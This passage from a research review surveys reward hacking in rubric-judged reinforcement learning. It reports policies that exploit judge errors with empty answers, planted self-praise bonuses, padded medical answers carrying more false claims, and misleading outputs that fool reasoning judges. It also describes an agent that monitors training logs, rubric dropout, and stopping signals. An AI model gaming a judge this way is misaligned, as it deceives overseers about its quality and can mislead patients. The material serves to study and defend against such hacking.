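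Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which error a policy will exploit first. If the policy produces a kind of empty response with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $q$, then a step with $N$ responses rewards it $Npq$ times on average. With 256 responses per step, a kind that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. A kind that fools the judge 90% of the time but makes up only 0.5% of responses is rewarded about 1.2 times, so the policy should find the less convincing kind first.

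Experiments on mathematics problems used judges that compared answers with a reference. The original policy produced flawed responses too rarely to exploit the judges' errors, so the policy was first fine-tuned to produce them more often. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest predicted number of rewards. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were correct in only six. The more accurate of two related judges (97.9% compared with 93.3%) was exploited more often because it accepted more of the empty responses that the policy produced.

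Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which is consistent with GRPO giving rare successes more weight. In a group of eight responses, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65, while six successes have 0.58 each. An empty response that the judge wrongly scores as a success therefore has the most influence on training when the policy rarely produces real successes.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge. The reward was the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Recording the two parts separately let them estimate when the policy began to exploit the bonus. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more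 common in good answers than in bad ones. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built a monitoring agent that reads training logs and compares early responses with later ones, without seeing the separate parts of the reward. It detected the hacking in all six runs. The best version's estimates of when hacking began fell within the reference range in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. This comparison covered only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

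### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric itself using the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. The panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

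| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this pattern. Items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

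Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The number may matter more to a patient than the proportion, since one false statement about a drug can cause harm even if the answer also contains many true ones.

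The prompt for the judges without a rubric still listed the five qualities in the table and told them to rate an answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions favour the untrained model's shorter answers. A judge with different instructions, or a patient who wanted more detail, might have been less critical of the longer answers.

The preference for the untrained model was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel's majority favoured that model in about 57% of the comparisons in which neither method of judging produced a tie. Yet the policy's HealthBench score rose during training. HealthBench's rubrics give 76% of their weight to content that should be present, so the benchmark can be used to find a training judge's mistakes but is less useful for finding what rubrics tend to leave out.

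### Are the reference judges right?

All of these findings use language models as the reference, and those models also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages separate scores for passes and failures so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

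The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of that judge's new credits, but because the two scored so similarly, the panel may have been wrong in many of those cases. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies, so the check doesn't measure how well the panel grades responses optimized for a judge's score.

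In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring got high scores from the reference judge by writing misleading outputs instead of useful answers. One 8-billion-parameter policy also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

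These policies fooled the same judge model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Exploitation did not increase over their policy's training run, but it might over a longer one.

A rising reference score is therefore weak evidence of quality, but a falling one is harder to dismiss. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a constant bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't make one judge's score fall while another's rises. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover a reference judge whose errors change with the policy's style. For example, a reference judge that penalizes long answers more than the training judge does would produce the same divergence. The best way to settle the question would be to have experts blindly grade responses from several points in training.

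### Stronger judges

Using a stronger judge reduces false credits more than any other measured change. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced the loss in overall quality, rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss is consistent with gaps in the rubrics, which a better judge can't fix.

Cost is the main obstacle to frequent checks with a reference judge. Yang and colleagues used theirs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per input token as GPT-4o-mini.

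### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a reference judge both graded the policy's answers to prompts from other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the two scores rose together until about step 240. The reference judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

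Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, removes a random part of each rubric at every step and computes the reward from what is left. All the responses in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. This is meant to stop a shortcut for satisfying one criterion, such as a fixed template that makes any answer look well organised, from earning a reward every time. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

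The table shows average reference scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and domain | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are more convincing than those in medicine. Yang and colleagues repeated one medical run, which trained the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The run in the table scored 26.2 and the other scored 23.1, about the same as the model trained without dropout. Since two runs of the same method can differ by three points, chance could explain every gain in medicine. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest model in science are probably real.

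The mathematics gives only a partial explanation. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, so that its advantage before standardisation is $\sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the average advantage shrinks by a factor of $1-f$, which GRPO's standardisation largely cancels. Dropout also adds noise with variance

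$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

With $f = 0.5$, dropout adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to an advantage of 0.5 that comes from a single criterion, but only 0.11 if the same advantage comes equally from five criteria. The signal is therefore less reliable for a response that excels on only one criterion. But noise alone should slow the learning of a shortcut without stopping it, and Yang and colleagues treat the formula as motivation rather than an established explanation.

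If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping one leaves the other to reward the same shortcut. Independent dropout at a 50% rate removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model and domain. However, the 2.8-point gain came from a comparison with the weaker of two independent-dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces it to about 0.9 points.

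Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter science model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain more from that than from dropout, since the same model reached 67.5 without dropout before falling to an average of 50.4.

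### Revising rubrics during training

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the scoring and the rubric. The judge scores each criterion separately on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so general remarks can't make up for missing content. A separate reward depends on whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the response.

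At the end of each training stage, the method shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also proposes a clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion, for example replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It accepts the change only if the new wording makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the requirement is the same.

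The table compares MetaRubric to ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO, neither of which revises the rubric. PubMedQA measures the accuracy of yes, no or maybe answers to biomedical questions, and the HealthBench-Hard figures are accuracy scores on HealthBench's most difficult conversations.

| Model | PubMedQA: GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric | HealthBench-Hard: GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
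| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO in every case, by as much as 20.4 points. But Dr. GRPO achieved most of those gains without changing the rubric, and MetaRubric's lead over it never exceeded 1.8 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences could be due to chance.

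Revising the rubric during training seems to matter in MetaRubric. Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. A new model trained on the final rubric scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 before training and 13.0 with the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric helps because it changes along with the policy's errors.

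This kind of revision can clarify a requirement but can't add one that the original rubric lacks. The medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study would need new items that penalise false or irrelevant statements. The researchers suggest adding such items but did not test them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each of 300 test questions, and measure how probable the same policy finds those responses without the rubric. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, they average

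$$\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\Big]$$

They call this the *self-internalization gap*. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with the rubric. At a gap of −0.3, each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric.

The rubric-guided responses are a sensible target because they scored much higher on the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, the untrained model received a reward of 0.75 from the panel when shown the rubric, while the trained policy never exceeded 0.38 without seeing it.

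In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and they peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, but the judge's own reward did not indicate that training should stop. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The difference was small because these policies declined only slightly. It could be much larger in a run like Yang and colleagues' science experiment, but neither study tested the signal there.

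The signal also can't detect what a rubric leaves out, because its target responses follow the same incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until training ended, yet the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric.
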